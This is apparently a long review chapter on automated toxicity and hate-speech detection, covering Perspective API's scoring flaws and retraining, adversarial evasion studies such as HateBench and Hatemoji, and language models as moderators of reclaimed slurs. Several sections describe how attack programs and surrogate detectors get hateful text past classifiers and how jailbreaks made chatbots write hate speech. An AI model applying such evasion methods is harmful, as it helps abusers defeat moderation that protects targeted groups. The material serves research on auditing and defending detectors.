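To be 80% sure that a comment is toxic on the site with 1% prevalence, a moderator would need a score of about 0.9975. The correction also affects comparisons between sites. If a researcher counts comments scoring above 0.8 on a hostile forum and a calm one, a larger share of the calm forum's count will be false alarms, so the two forums will seem more alike than they are.

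Perspective's scores can also mislead comparisons between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, so a study could find that German users are ruder when only the scoring differs.

In Jigsaw's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, a score of 0.8 instead means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. This matches how Jigsaw collected its labels. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* describes a data set in which 3 to 10 people rated most comments, so that a model could learn to predict how likely a person is to object.

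If 8 out of 10 people object to a comment, that share stays the same however many other toxic comments the site has. But the classifier has to estimate the share from similar-looking comments, and the proportion of those that are toxic varies by site. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the score matches neither the prevalence of toxicity nor the level of agreement among annotators.

### Missing text and missing context

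Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 80 to 90 words of English, according to a 2023 study that Hartmann and colleagues cite. Jigsaw's published documentation did not mention this limit. A long comment that began politely and ended in abuse could get a low score. Until the service closes, anyone can check the limit by moving an insult from the start of a long text to the end.

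Perspective also had no information about who wrote a comment, whom it addressed or what came before it. "You're dead tonight" would get the same score whether it came from a friend before a football match or from a stalker. Most classifiers of the time had this limitation. It matters most for counter-speech and reclaimed slurs, where the speaker and the conversation can change the meaning completely.

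### Scoring the same sentences again

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain the model, since people invent new insults and critics kept finding errors. But users could not request an older version or see which one had produced a score. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group and warned that it could not announce them all.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured what had changed by rescoring old text. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection published in 2020 of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each cut in two. In a test, a language model continues the first part, called the prompt, and Perspective scores the continuation.

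When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, about 10,000 that had been above the 0.5 threshold fell below it, and 232 rose above it. They report a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts, but the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

Many of the largest changes were clearly corrections. A sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, presumably because the old version had treated "Semen" as the English word. A sentence that began "Arthropods are invertebrate animals" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Most of the largest increases were for sentences with swear words in unusual forms, which the old version had missed. But these are the most extreme changes, so they do not show how many of the other 10,000 were corrections too.

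The 49% probably also overstates how much scores changed on ordinary text. RealToxicityPrompts selected sentences by their old scores, 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. Highly toxic sentences are rare on the web, so searching for 25,000 with scores above 0.75 would also have collected many of the old version's false alarms. Any new version that made different mistakes would give many of those sentences lower scores, even if it was no more accurate overall. Rescoring a random sample of web text would give a better estimate of the typical change.

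### How rankings changed

The changes also affected HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University that compared 37 language models. HELM's operators had scored each model's text around the time they added the model, so different versions of Perspective could have scored different models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the text in April 2023. The main measure was the share of a model's continuations that Perspective classified as toxic. Its value changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank.

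OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, with first being the least toxic, because the share of its outputs scored as toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Such a small change could move it that far because the models were so close together, with only 1.5 percentage points between 20th and 34th place after rescoring. Perspective was therefore not precise enough to support this ranking, even without retraining. The least toxic models, mostly from Cohere, where the researchers worked, stayed near the top.

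Retraining could also make a new method for reducing toxicity look better than it was. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text from one such method, UDDIA, published only months earlier. The same text's expected maximum toxicity, the average across prompts of the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. A researcher who compared new scores for one method with old published scores for another could therefore have found a difference of almost ten points caused by Perspective alone. UDDIA also compared less favorably with older methods once all of them were rescored.

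Many researchers rescored the continuations but kept the published scores for the prompts. The football sentence then stayed among the "toxic" prompts, where its harmless continuations lowered the average. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the models appeared more toxic, especially after toxic prompts.

They recommend that researchers publish the generated text and the date of scoring, and rescore older text before comparing it with new results. For a benchmark that keeps adding models, they suggest rescoring a fixed set of sentences each time. If the scores for that set change, the operators should rescore every model's output. Checking the fixed set takes little work and would have exposed the problem in HELM, but nobody will be able to rescore text with Perspective once it closes.

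### When the same classifier filters and grades

Some language model developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data. Hartmann and colleagues name Google and DeepMind among them. If researchers then use Perspective to test the finished model, the test is not an independent check on the filtering.

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of open abuse but only 20% of abuse by insinuation. The training data contains 100 passages of each, and the language model later generates each kind as often as it appeared in training.

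| | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Openly abusive passages the model writes | 100 | 10 |
| Insinuating passages the model writes | 100 | 80 |
| All toxic passages | 200 | 90 |
| Passages the classifier flags | 110 | 25 |

Filtering reduces the true number of toxic passages by 55% but the measured number by 77%. Most of the remaining toxic passages contain the kind of abuse that the classifier rarely catches.

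The classifier's false alarms are equally hard to see. If the filter removes harmless posts by gay men, the model learns to write fewer posts like them. The same classifier would have marked such posts as toxic, so writing fewer of them improves the model's toxicity score.

Researchers also used Perspective's scores to label training text for DExperts, a method that steers a language model away from toxic wording, and then used Perspective to grade the result. A method trained this way can score well by learning Perspective's mistakes.

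Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the size of these effects. They base their case on reasoning and the literature they reviewed. One could test it by asking people to grade text from two models that differ only in whether Perspective filtered their training data. If the human grades showed a much smaller improvement than Perspective's scores, the circularity would be a serious source of error.

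### The case for Perspective

Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw made them easier to find. Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, advice on thresholds and much of its training data, including individual ratings from almost 9,000 people. Rieder and Skop could read the project's public code and interview people who had worked on it, which is rarely possible with the moderation tools of large internet companies. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding from the amount of criticism that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors.

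Fortune (2017) reported the complaint that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%. Jigsaw tried to reduce such errors by training Perspective on additional Wikipedia text that it assumed was harmless. Despite its errors on real posts, Perspective usually did better on HateDay's random tweets than the classifiers built by academics.

For moderation, silent retraining was often an advantage. A newspaper sorting today's comments needs the best available ranking and does not need last year's comments to get the same scores. The New York Times told Jigsaw that it had opened about a third more articles to comments since adopting the tool. This is a customer's statement in a press release, without a comparison group, but Perspective was better suited to sorting comments than to ranking language models.

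Jigsaw could have served both groups by keeping old versions available to researchers while moderators used the newest. That would have cost more, and Jigsaw had good reason to retire some old versions because they were biased. Even without doing this, Jigsaw could have put a version number on every score so that researchers knew which results they could compare.

### What should replace it

Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor. It should have numbered versions, a clear statement of what it measures, and separate tests for each language. It should account for the speaker, the target and the conversation, and its scores should reflect how much people agree. They want independent auditors to check it continuously and affected communities to help define toxicity. The model and its training data should be open to inspection, and the same tool should not be used both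 to label training data and to evaluate the models trained on it. Several institutions should share the cost, so the service continues if one withdraws.

Some of these aims conflict. To judge a comment in context, a service would have to process more personal data about the people involved, and publishing details about annotators could compromise their privacy. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge the privacy risk but do not estimate what the service would cost.

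They find no existing classifier that combines proper versioning with a clear statement of what it measures. Detoxify, a widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its default model name always points to the latest version, so scores could again change without notice. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, users discussing Perspective's closure were already turning to general language models.

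To preserve some record of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets between May and August 2026 and released the results for 5.9 million texts. Each record has six scores, plus the time of the request because Perspective gives no version number. If Jigsaw updated the model during those months, the archive may mix versions. The release omits the texts, partly to respect the datasets' licences. Users must retrieve them from the original sources, and some posts may no longer be available.

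The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, so researchers can compare the scores its texts received in 2020, 2023 and 2026. They can also run a new classifier on the same texts and see where it differs from Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the archived scores as correct answers in new evaluations, because that would carry over the old errors. The archive cannot score new text, so Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language and the annotation guidelines before the service closes.

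## Text written to fool the classifier

People who want to post abuse can keep changing their wording until a classifier lets it through. Researchers have imitated them to find out how often this works. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) paid annotators to write text that would fool a hate speech model and retrained the model after each of four rounds, which made it much harder to fool. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had language models write hate speech and used programs to alter it until a detector no longer flagged it. The most effective program got over 96% of hateful texts past each of the three detectors it attacked.

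### Misspellings, added words and codes

This kind of evasion has existed for as long as the classifiers have. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* appeared in 2017, the year Jigsaw launched Perspective. It compares Perspective's scores for phrases from the Perspective website before and after small alterations.

A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tried three kinds of alteration on seven hate speech models: changing the spelling of words, changing the spaces between them, and adding harmless words. Every model was vulnerable to some extent. Combining two of these alterations completely defeated the models that worked with whole words, severely weakened those that worked with sequences of characters, and significantly weakened Perspective.

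Another of their results helps explain why misspelling worked so well. Most of the models wrongly labelled offensive tweets as hateful, but one correctly passed 89% of them. Over 40% of the words in these tweets were missing from that model's small vocabulary. The model treated all missing words as the same "unknown" word, which it had learned to associate with harmless text. A misspelled slur can also become an unknown word. Adding harmless words leaves the slur intact but lowers the total score.

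Coded vocabulary is harder to study because a code works best while few outsiders know it. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes real posts with invented insults, everyday words used as insults, and altered spellings, though it does not measure how often such posts get past a filter. One of its examples of a deliberate misspelling could also be ordinary African American English. A filter that treats unusual spelling as a sign of evasion might therefore wrongly flag even more text in that dialect.

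### Four rounds of writing and retraining

Vidgen and colleagues started with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and trained it on 468,928 texts from 11 public datasets. They then hired 20 annotators at £16 an hour and trained them to recognise hate speech. An annotator typed a text into a website and immediately saw whether the model had misclassified it. The annotators made up their own texts, unlike the workers in Beat the Machine, who had searched for existing pages. They could try to get hate speech past the model or make it flag harmless text. Other annotators checked the labels, and experts decided disputed cases.

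In the first round, the annotators relied on their own ideas. In the second, the researchers gave them a list of 22 types of text that earlier studies had found difficult for classifiers. In the third, the annotators looked for real hateful posts and changed each one substantially before trying it. In the fourth, each annotator focused on one group at a time and searched online forums for both subtle hate against that group and harmless discussion that resembled it.

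| Round | Texts | Harmless texts wrongly flagged | Hateful texts missed | All texts misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 64.6% | 49.2% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 38.9% | 29.7% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 20.5% | 35.1% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 23.7% | 31.7% | 27.7% |

(The paper's text swaps the figures for harmless and hateful texts in the first and last rounds, but the counts fit the table.)

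The annotators fooled the first model with more than half of their texts and the last with just over a quarter. Wrong flags fell by nearly two-thirds between the first and last rounds, and misses fell by about a third. Most of the remaining misses were subtler kinds of hate. From the second round on, the models missed 18% of threats, 46% of implicit hate, and 55% of texts that praised or justified hateful people, groups or events.

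Vidgen and colleagues argue that these rates understate the model's progress, because the annotators became more skilled. But the rates for later rounds include texts that annotators wrote as the second half of a pair, without seeing the model's answers. The project's overall error rate of 36.6% can be reproduced only by counting those texts. The drop after the first round may therefore come partly from the change in the task.

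### Pairs that differ by a few words

From the second round on, half of the texts were edited versions of the other half. Annotators changed as little as possible to turn a hateful text into a harmless one, or the reverse. For example, they replaced "black people" with "the local council", negated an attack (as in "Muslims are not a threat to the UK"), turned an attack into praise, or quoted it to criticise it.

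The pairs are meant to stop the model from relying on single words. Once both versions are in the training set, the words they share no longer predict the label, and the model has to use the words that differ.

The results on HateCheck fit this explanation. After training on the first round, which had no pairs and was 65% hateful, the model got 91% of HateCheck's hateful cases right but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than the original model did. The final model, which had also trained on the second and third rounds, got 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones right. But the pairs were introduced along with the list of difficult types, so they may not explain all of the improvement. Training one model with the pairs and another with an equal number of unpaired texts would separate the two effects.

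### How well the gains carried over

A model should also do better on texts written without that particular model in mind. Vidgen and colleagues set aside a tenth of each round for testing, and about half of these texts came from annotators whose work was not in the training data. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training data | Round 3 test texts | Round 4 test texts |
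|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Public datasets and round 1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–2 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–3 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 2 only | 77.4 | 74.9 |

Adding the first round's data did not improve scores on these later texts. Adding the second round's data raised them by about 14 points, and the third round's data made little further difference. A model trained on the second round alone, about 8,000 texts, did as well as one also trained on the public datasets.

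Some of the 14 points may reflect differences in definitions rather than poor data. The public datasets use various definitions, and some label general toxicity rather than hate. A model trained only on them had no examples labeled under this project's definition, while the later models did.

Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. HateCheck is not a fully independent test either, because Vidgen helped create it and the list of difficult types covers some of the same weaknesses. Only 21 of the project's 41,255 texts match a HateCheck case, ignoring capitals and punctuation, which is too few to explain the rise. The broader similarity between the two sets is a bigger concern.

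### Do the invented texts resemble real posts?

An annotator rewarded for fooling a model may write things that nobody would post. Vidgen and colleagues found that some texts in the second round were unrealistic and others repeated one sentence with different group names. They banned such templates and had annotators start from real posts. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, then fell from 0.815 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth, so whether the model was wrong about some of the later texts may be a matter of opinion.

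Results on real posts support the objection. Shen and colleagues tested a model from this project on posts that people had written on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. It had a macro F1 of 0.660, compared with 0.679 for Perspective and 0.742 for TweetHate, an open model trained on tweets. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, a 2026 replication, found that the project's model beat Perspective but was well behind TweetHate. On HateDay's random English tweets, a Facebook classifier trained by the same method had less than half Perspective's average precision. The method seems to teach a model to handle difficult sentences, which are only a small part of what a platform receives.

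Texts that rarely fool a model can still be useful for training it. *NaturalAdversaries* (Gabriel, Palangi and Choi, 2022) compared two ways of automatically making test texts from the texts in *Learning from the Worst*. Existing programs changed a few words of a text. The researchers' own program found the words that most influenced a classifier and had a small language model write a new text around them.

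| Method | Texts that people found natural | Texts that fooled the classifier | HateCheck F1 after training on 150 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | – | 55.0 |
| Altered words, first program | 53% | 69% | 55.6 |
| Altered words, second program | 27% | 30% | 55.9 |
| New text around influential words | 73% | 21% | 56.7 |

The most natural texts fooled the classifier least often but improved it most. The gains are too small to be conclusive, and the gap of about one point between the methods could be chance. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a set of test texts only by how often it fools the classifier.

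### The same method with emoji

In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) started with a model trained on all four rounds and ran three more, in which every text had to contain an emoji. The model had seen few emoji before, and its error rate on the annotators' texts rose by 35 percentage points to over 60%. Retraining on about 2,000 of the new texts lowered the error rate by 24 points, and another round of retraining lowered it by only one more. The model's F1 on the older texts without emoji barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

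The researchers also built a test set of 3,930 short statements, modelled on HateCheck and on hateful tweets they had collected. Perspective correctly classified 98% of one group of hateful sentences when they named their target in words, but 14% when an emoji replaced the name.

| Model | Hateful statements right | Harmless statements right |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 70.6% | 65.3% |
| Model before the emoji rounds | 77.0% | 79.9% |
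| After one emoji round | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| After two | 87.6% | 84.9% |
| After three | 89.6% | 82.0% |

One round of retraining cut the share of hate that the model missed from 23% to under 10%, and the share of harmless statements it wrongly flagged from 20% to 17.5%. As in the earlier rounds, each new text had a counterpart with the opposite label, which probably helped keep wrong flags down.

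The model had two problems that don't show in the averages. It still flagged more than half of the neutral sentences that mention a group and contain no emoji, such as a statement that someone's new manager is a woman. And after two emoji rounds, it got only 64% of harmless sentences in which emoji replace letters right, while Perspective got 82%. The model may have learned to treat the odd spelling as a sign of hate, as happened to models trained on HateCheck.

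Kirk and colleagues point out that annotators eventually run out of ideas and that a small team may have its own habits. The test statements are also simple and only in English. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can close a gap with little data once someone has noticed it.

### Hate speech from language models

A language model can produce abuse faster than people can. Shen and colleagues give the example of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the politics board of the forum 4chan. Bots that used it posted 15,000 messages there in one day, around a tenth of all posts on the board.

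To test whether detectors recognise such text, the researchers asked six language models for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 groups. They did this with and without "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Three people labelled the answers. Excluding refusals, the set contained 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 harmless ones. The table shows the macro F1 of four of the eight detectors, this time on a scale of 0 to 1.

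| Text from | Perspective | OpenAI moderation service | TweetHate | *Learning from the Worst* model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.878 | 0.905 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4 | 0.621 | 0.658 | 0.824 | 0.710 |
| Vicuna | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.949 | 0.892 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.855 | 0.899 | 0.917 | 0.895 |
| Dolly2 | 0.809 | 0.852 | 0.787 | 0.784 |
| OPT | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.731 | 0.687 |

In Shen and colleagues' tests, Perspective did badly on GPT-4's texts because it flagged too many harmless ones. It correctly passed only 46.3% of them, compared with 81.5% of GPT-3.5's. Its F1 score implies that it caught about 98% of GPT-4's hateful texts, slightly more than for GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues conclude from the low scores on GPT-4 that detectors struggle to identify hate speech from newer language models, but Perspective's results don't show that difficulty.

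Swearing is the likely cause of the false positives. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts and GPT-3.5 in 17%, often to make praise more emphatic. A platform worried about automated hate would be misled by the F1 alone and might lower its threshold, which would produce more false positives.

### Campaigns that adapt to the detector

The second part of HateBench simulates an attacker who alters each hateful text until the detector no longer flags it. Shen and colleagues ran five programs on 120 machine-written texts that Perspective, OpenAI's service and TweetHate had all flagged. The programs changed characters, substituted words or had a language model rephrase the whole text. In a further test, the researchers stopped the strongest word-substituting program from changing any word that names a group.

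An altered text is useful to the attacker only if it is still hateful, so three of the researchers also compared a sample of the altered texts with the originals. In each cell, the first number is the share of texts that got past the detector, and the second is the share of the sampled texts that were as hateful as the originals.

| Alteration | Perspective | OpenAI | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
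| Changed characters | 78% / 76% | 73% / 88% | 76% / 81% |
| Substituted words (strongest program) | 97% / 73% | 97% / 93% | 98% / 86% |
| The same, leaving group names alone | 85% / 95% | 96% / 96% | 95% / 100% |
| Rephrased whole text | 82% / 35% | 94% / 44% | 83% / 39% |

Multiplying the two numbers gives a rough estimate of real success. By that estimate, rephrasing got only 29% to 42% of the original texts through with their hate intact, so it was less effective than it looks from the first number alone. Leaving group names alone lowered the first number but raised the estimate for Perspective from 71% to 81%. The second numbers come from 30 texts or fewer per cell, so differences of a few points mean little.

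The programs needed the detector's score after each change, and most methods took over 100 attempts per text. An attacker could realistically do this with a public scoring service such as Perspective. On a social media site, however, someone who posts a message usually learns only whether it stays up, and 100 nearly identical posts would attract attention.

An attacker could avoid this by training a copy of the detector and practising on that. The researchers' copies gave the same answer as the originals on 93% to 96% of texts, but texts that fooled a copy got past the real detector only 21% to 51% of the time. Each text needed only one attempt on the real detector, and for Perspective, preparing a text took about one-thirteenth as long. To build the copies, the researchers first had to collect the detectors' answers to about 5,800 texts. When they used only 100, success against TweetHate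 fell from about 50% to 23%.

### What the replication found

The replication repeated the attacks on the same 120 texts. For Perspective and TweetHate, most success rates were within one percentage point of the originals, and the largest difference was 3.5 points.

However, the 120 texts were slightly too easy. When choosing them, Shen and colleagues counted a text as flagged if OpenAI's service scored it above 0.055, but when judging the attacks, they counted it as passed if it scored below 0.37. Six of the texts already scored between the two thresholds, so they counted as successes without any alteration. With a new random sample and consistent thresholds, success rates against OpenAI's service and TweetHate were 6.2 points lower on average. The six texts cannot explain the drop for TweetHate, whose threshold had stayed the same. Chance may have contributed, and so may the mix of texts,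 because jailbroken models had written fewer of the original 120 than random sampling would give.

According to the replication, HateBench somewhat overestimated the effects but its main findings hold. The ranking of the methods by success stayed nearly the same.

OpenAI had replaced its moderation model in the meantime. Success rates against the new model, the September 2024 version, differed by about 5 points on average and were mostly lower. The model improved most, by 13 points, against word substitution that left group names alone. Changing characters, the least successful method, still worked on 71% of the original texts. The replication used the old threshold of 0.37 for the new model, so some of the improvement may only be because the new model gives higher scores in general. Ruling this out would require comparing the two models at thresholds where they wrongly flag the same share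 of harmless text.

The language models had changed too. The replication sent the same requests to the six original models and three newer ones. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and the openly available gpt-oss-20b, produced no hateful texts, although GPT-4 had produced 321 in the first study. GPT-3.5's total fell from 1,079 to 455. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, which anyone can download, produced 1,253, the most of any model. The three models that produced none resisted two known jailbreaks, which OpenAI may have blocked specifically, so other prompts might still work. An attacker can also use a different model.

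The language model GPT-5-mini labelled the new texts. On the 7,838 texts from the first study, its labels matched the human annotators' 86.4% of the time. It called harmless text hateful (748 cases) more often than it called hateful text harmless (270), which makes the three zeros for hateful text more credible. The researchers also checked 100 texts from each model by hand and agreed with every label for GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b.

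The labels are a weaker basis for comparing detectors. OpenAI's newer moderation model scored highest on the new texts, but OpenAI also made the model that labelled them, and the two models may make the same mistakes. On the texts that people had labelled, TweetHate still scored slightly higher.

The replication's scores for individual language models are also hard to compare with the first study's. Perspective scores 0.933 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.593 on text from OPT, a much wider gap than in the first study. This is probably because the replication reports F1 for hateful texts only, which tends to be higher when more of the texts are hateful. In the first study, 72% of GPT-3.5's texts were hateful and 27% of OPT's. The replication also states that detectors do worse on newer models such as GPT-5, but this measure cannot show whether they miss hateful texts from GPT-5 if GPT-5 produced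 none.

### Defences and their false positives

Retraining on deceptive text is the best-measured defence. In both *Learning from the Worst* and *Hatemoji*, it reduced missed hate without increasing false positives overall, provided that the training data included harmless counterparts. However, Gröndahl and colleagues found that training on altered text helped only in part, and that character-based models were consistently harder to fool than word-based ones.

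Lowering the threshold would be simpler, but the programs in HateBench stop changing a text as soon as it passes, so they would probably make a few more changes before stopping. A lower threshold could also cause many harmless texts from other users to be flagged. With thresholds chosen in the replication to maximise F1, Perspective flagged 595 texts about gay people, and 508 of them were harmless. The first study's results did not show this problem, which suggests that the choice of threshold caused it.

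Some defences aim to reduce false positives instead. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) tests ways to correct Perspective's handling of negated sentences, a weakness that HateCheck had found in 2020. On one set of negated comments, Perspective alone classified only 0.3% as non-toxic. Two of the methods lowered the score by over 30% for more than 250 of 418 comments. Every comment in this test was supposed to count as harmless, so a method that lowered all scores would also have done well, even though it would have let more hate through. A fair test would also include hateful sentences with a negation, such as a claim that some group's lives do not matter.

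Shen and colleagues suggest watching for users who send a detector many nearly identical texts, because attack programs find a text's weak points this way. They did not test this, and it could block auditors such as Hartmann and colleagues, who also send many versions of the same text.

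## Language models as moderators: the test of reclaimed slurs

A language model used as a moderator is given a written policy with each post and generates a verdict, sometimes with a reason. Some systems return a probability instead. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, is given a policy and a text and asked whether the text breaks the policy. It gives a raw score to every word that could come next, but only the scores for "Yes" and "No" are used. If "Yes" gets 1.2 and "No" gets 0.4 (invented numbers), the formula from the breast-screening example converts the difference of 0.8 into a 69% probability of a violation. An operator using a threshold of 50% would flag the text.

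Other models work from a fixed list of harms. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, was trained on 13 kinds of harm. It labels whether a user's request to a chatbot is harmful, whether the chatbot's reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Its output does not include the kind of harm, and an operator who wants a different rule would have to retrain it. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels a text safe or unsafe and assigns unsafe texts to one or more of 14 hazards from a public list.

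Operators can give a general model such as GPT-4o any moderation policy. But *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) points out that the model's developer also gives it instructions, which take priority over the operator's. A forum for gay men could write a rule that lets members use a reclaimed slur, and the model might still reject posts containing it.

### Where language models beat older classifiers

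Language models show the clearest gains on sentences that can be judged without further context. On HateCheck, the four language models that Wang and Song tested in 2026 had a balanced accuracy of 95% to 97%, compared with 80% for Perspective in 2025.

Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge because their meaning can depend on who wrote them, and a moderator often knows nothing about the author. Perspective had wrongly flagged most of the reclaimed slurs in HateCheck, so it was unclear whether its replacements would do better.

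In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested this on 300 texts, 100 each for the n-word, the b-word and a homophobic slur for gay men. They compared four moderation systems (OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) with four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama, which the paper calls WildChat). They also tested Perspective.

At least five people from the community concerned had labelled each text. They had to assume that the author belonged to the group, then decide whether the slur expressed pride, friendship within the group or neither. Chance and Chang counted the first two answers as "reclaimed" and the third as "derogatory", and compared the majority's label with each system's.

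### Agreement close to chance

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares two sets of labels and is 0 at chance level. Over all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. About 59% of the texts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's service beat that, and only when the prompt included definitions of the two labels.

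WildGuard did worst, with an accuracy of 37%, and flagged every reclaimed text as a harmful request. Its developers built it to check what people ask of a chatbot, and a post that asks for nothing is an unusual input. The result is a good reason not to use WildGuard to moderate a social media site, but it is weak evidence of how well WildGuard checks chatbot requests.

Training a model for moderation made no consistent difference. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the general model it is based on, but GPT-4o did slightly better than OpenAI's moderation service, and Llama 3.1 and Llama Guard 3 were almost level. Perspective ranked near the bottom.

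Results were best for the sexist slur and worst for the racist one. Annotators also agreed most on the sexist slur and least on the racist one. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, taken from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), the study that produced the texts.

| Slur | Agreement among annotators (alpha) | Systems' agreement with the majority (kappa) |
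|---|---|---|
| Sexist | 0.21 | Highest of the three |
| Homophobic | 0.15 | Above zero for some model families, below for others |
| Racist | 0.06 | Below zero for nearly every system, 0.04 at best |

Chance and Chang conclude that the systems serve Black users worst. They may be right, but the labels for the racist slur are too unreliable to establish it. A standard formula estimates the correlation between the average answers of two separate panels as kα / (1 + (k − 1)α), where k is the number of people on each panel and α is the agreement between individuals. For panels of six, that gives about 0.61 for the sexist slur and 0.28 for the racist one. If the published alphas hold for the question about reclamation, a second panel of Black annotators would agree poorly with the first. It would be fairer to compare the systems with how well one community member matches the majority of the others,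 much like Resnick and colleagues' rater equivalence.

The low agreement doesn't justify the flags. Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the racist and homophobic slurs at high rates, almost always as hate. Its definition of hate covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics", which a friendly greeting doesn't do. When people from the community cannot agree that a post is abusive, a platform has little justification for deleting it automatically.

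### What happened when the prompt included definitions

Chance and Chang ran the general models with two prompts. In the first, they asked only whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. In the second, they defined reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or shared identity, and derogatory use as disparagement.

The second prompt improved some models' labels and worsened others'. Gemma 2's label changes were more often right than wrong for all three slurs. Llama 3.1 and WildLlama changed labels about as often as Gemma 2, but mostly for the worse. Four systems, including GPT-4o and ShieldGemma, gained between 0.11 and 0.27 in F1 for detecting reclaimed use.

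The definitions may not have caused the improvement, though, because the second prompt also told the model to assume that the author belonged to the group. The annotators had worked under that assumption, but the first prompt left it out. The second prompt also changed the model's role from content moderator to expert in sociolinguistics. A third prompt with the assumption but no definitions would show how much the definitions added.

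For ShieldGemma, Chance and Chang instead added to the hate speech policy a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, still below the 0.74 that a program would score on these texts by calling them all reclaimed. The statement lowered the average violation probability by 0.13 for reclaimed texts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the racist slur, the two reductions were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13), so the statement made ShieldGemma more lenient without making it much better at telling the uses apart. For the sexist slur, the probability fell more for derogatory texts. The homophobic slur must account for most of the overall difference, so the statement probably helped there.

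The models also had to choose which of eight contexts a slur appeared in, such as a quotation, sarcasm or counter-speech. A random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. When given definitions of the contexts, Gemma 2 improved from 25% to 41% and GPT-4o from 35% to 40%. WildLlama fell from 28% to 5% because it used only three of the eight answers.

The models' explanations changed more consistently than their labels. The models began to repeat words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", for all three slurs, and dropped more specific observations about emoji or affectionate tone. Chance and Chang take this as a sign of shallower reasoning, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it from word counts. A human moderator given the same definitions would probably repeat them too. Even so, the finding is a reason for operators not to treat a fluent explanation as evidence that the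 model applied the rule correctly.

### Problems with the audit's design

Of the 300 texts, 146 came from Twitter and 141 from the data set for *Learning from the Worst*, whose annotators invented texts to fool a classifier. Asking what an invented text means if a gay man wrote it is a thought experiment, since a paid annotator actually wrote it. Chance and colleagues also selected texts that Detoxify, a classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, rated as either highly toxic or not toxic. Perspective's poor result might therefore not hold for ordinary posts.

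A sample of 100 texts per slur is too small to distinguish a kappa of −0.05 from zero. The 21 annotators came from networks for people in AI research, such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, and may not be typical of their communities. Chance and colleagues do not claim that the annotators are typical, and argue that no small group could be.

Treating "neither" as "derogatory" also creates errors. Someone who quotes a slur to complain about it is neither reclaiming it nor insulting anyone, so a model that allows the text can be marked wrong for a sensible decision. The same problem affects systems that output only "safe" or "unsafe", because Chance and Chang counted "unsafe" as "derogatory" and "safe" as "reclaimed", but a post can be derogatory without being hate speech. OpenAI's service gave many derogatory uses of the sexist slur hate scores near zero, which may be correct if one friend was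 insulting another. ShieldGemma's policy explicitly prohibits racial slurs, so some of its flags may have followed that rule.

The results for OpenAI's moderation service need particular caution. Chance and Chang report that the service generated labels and explanations, but they also say it returns scores. *Model-Dependent Moderation* describes it as returning only scores and yes-or-no classifications. The generated text probably came from a general model connected to the service, which would explain why the results were so similar to GPT-4o's.

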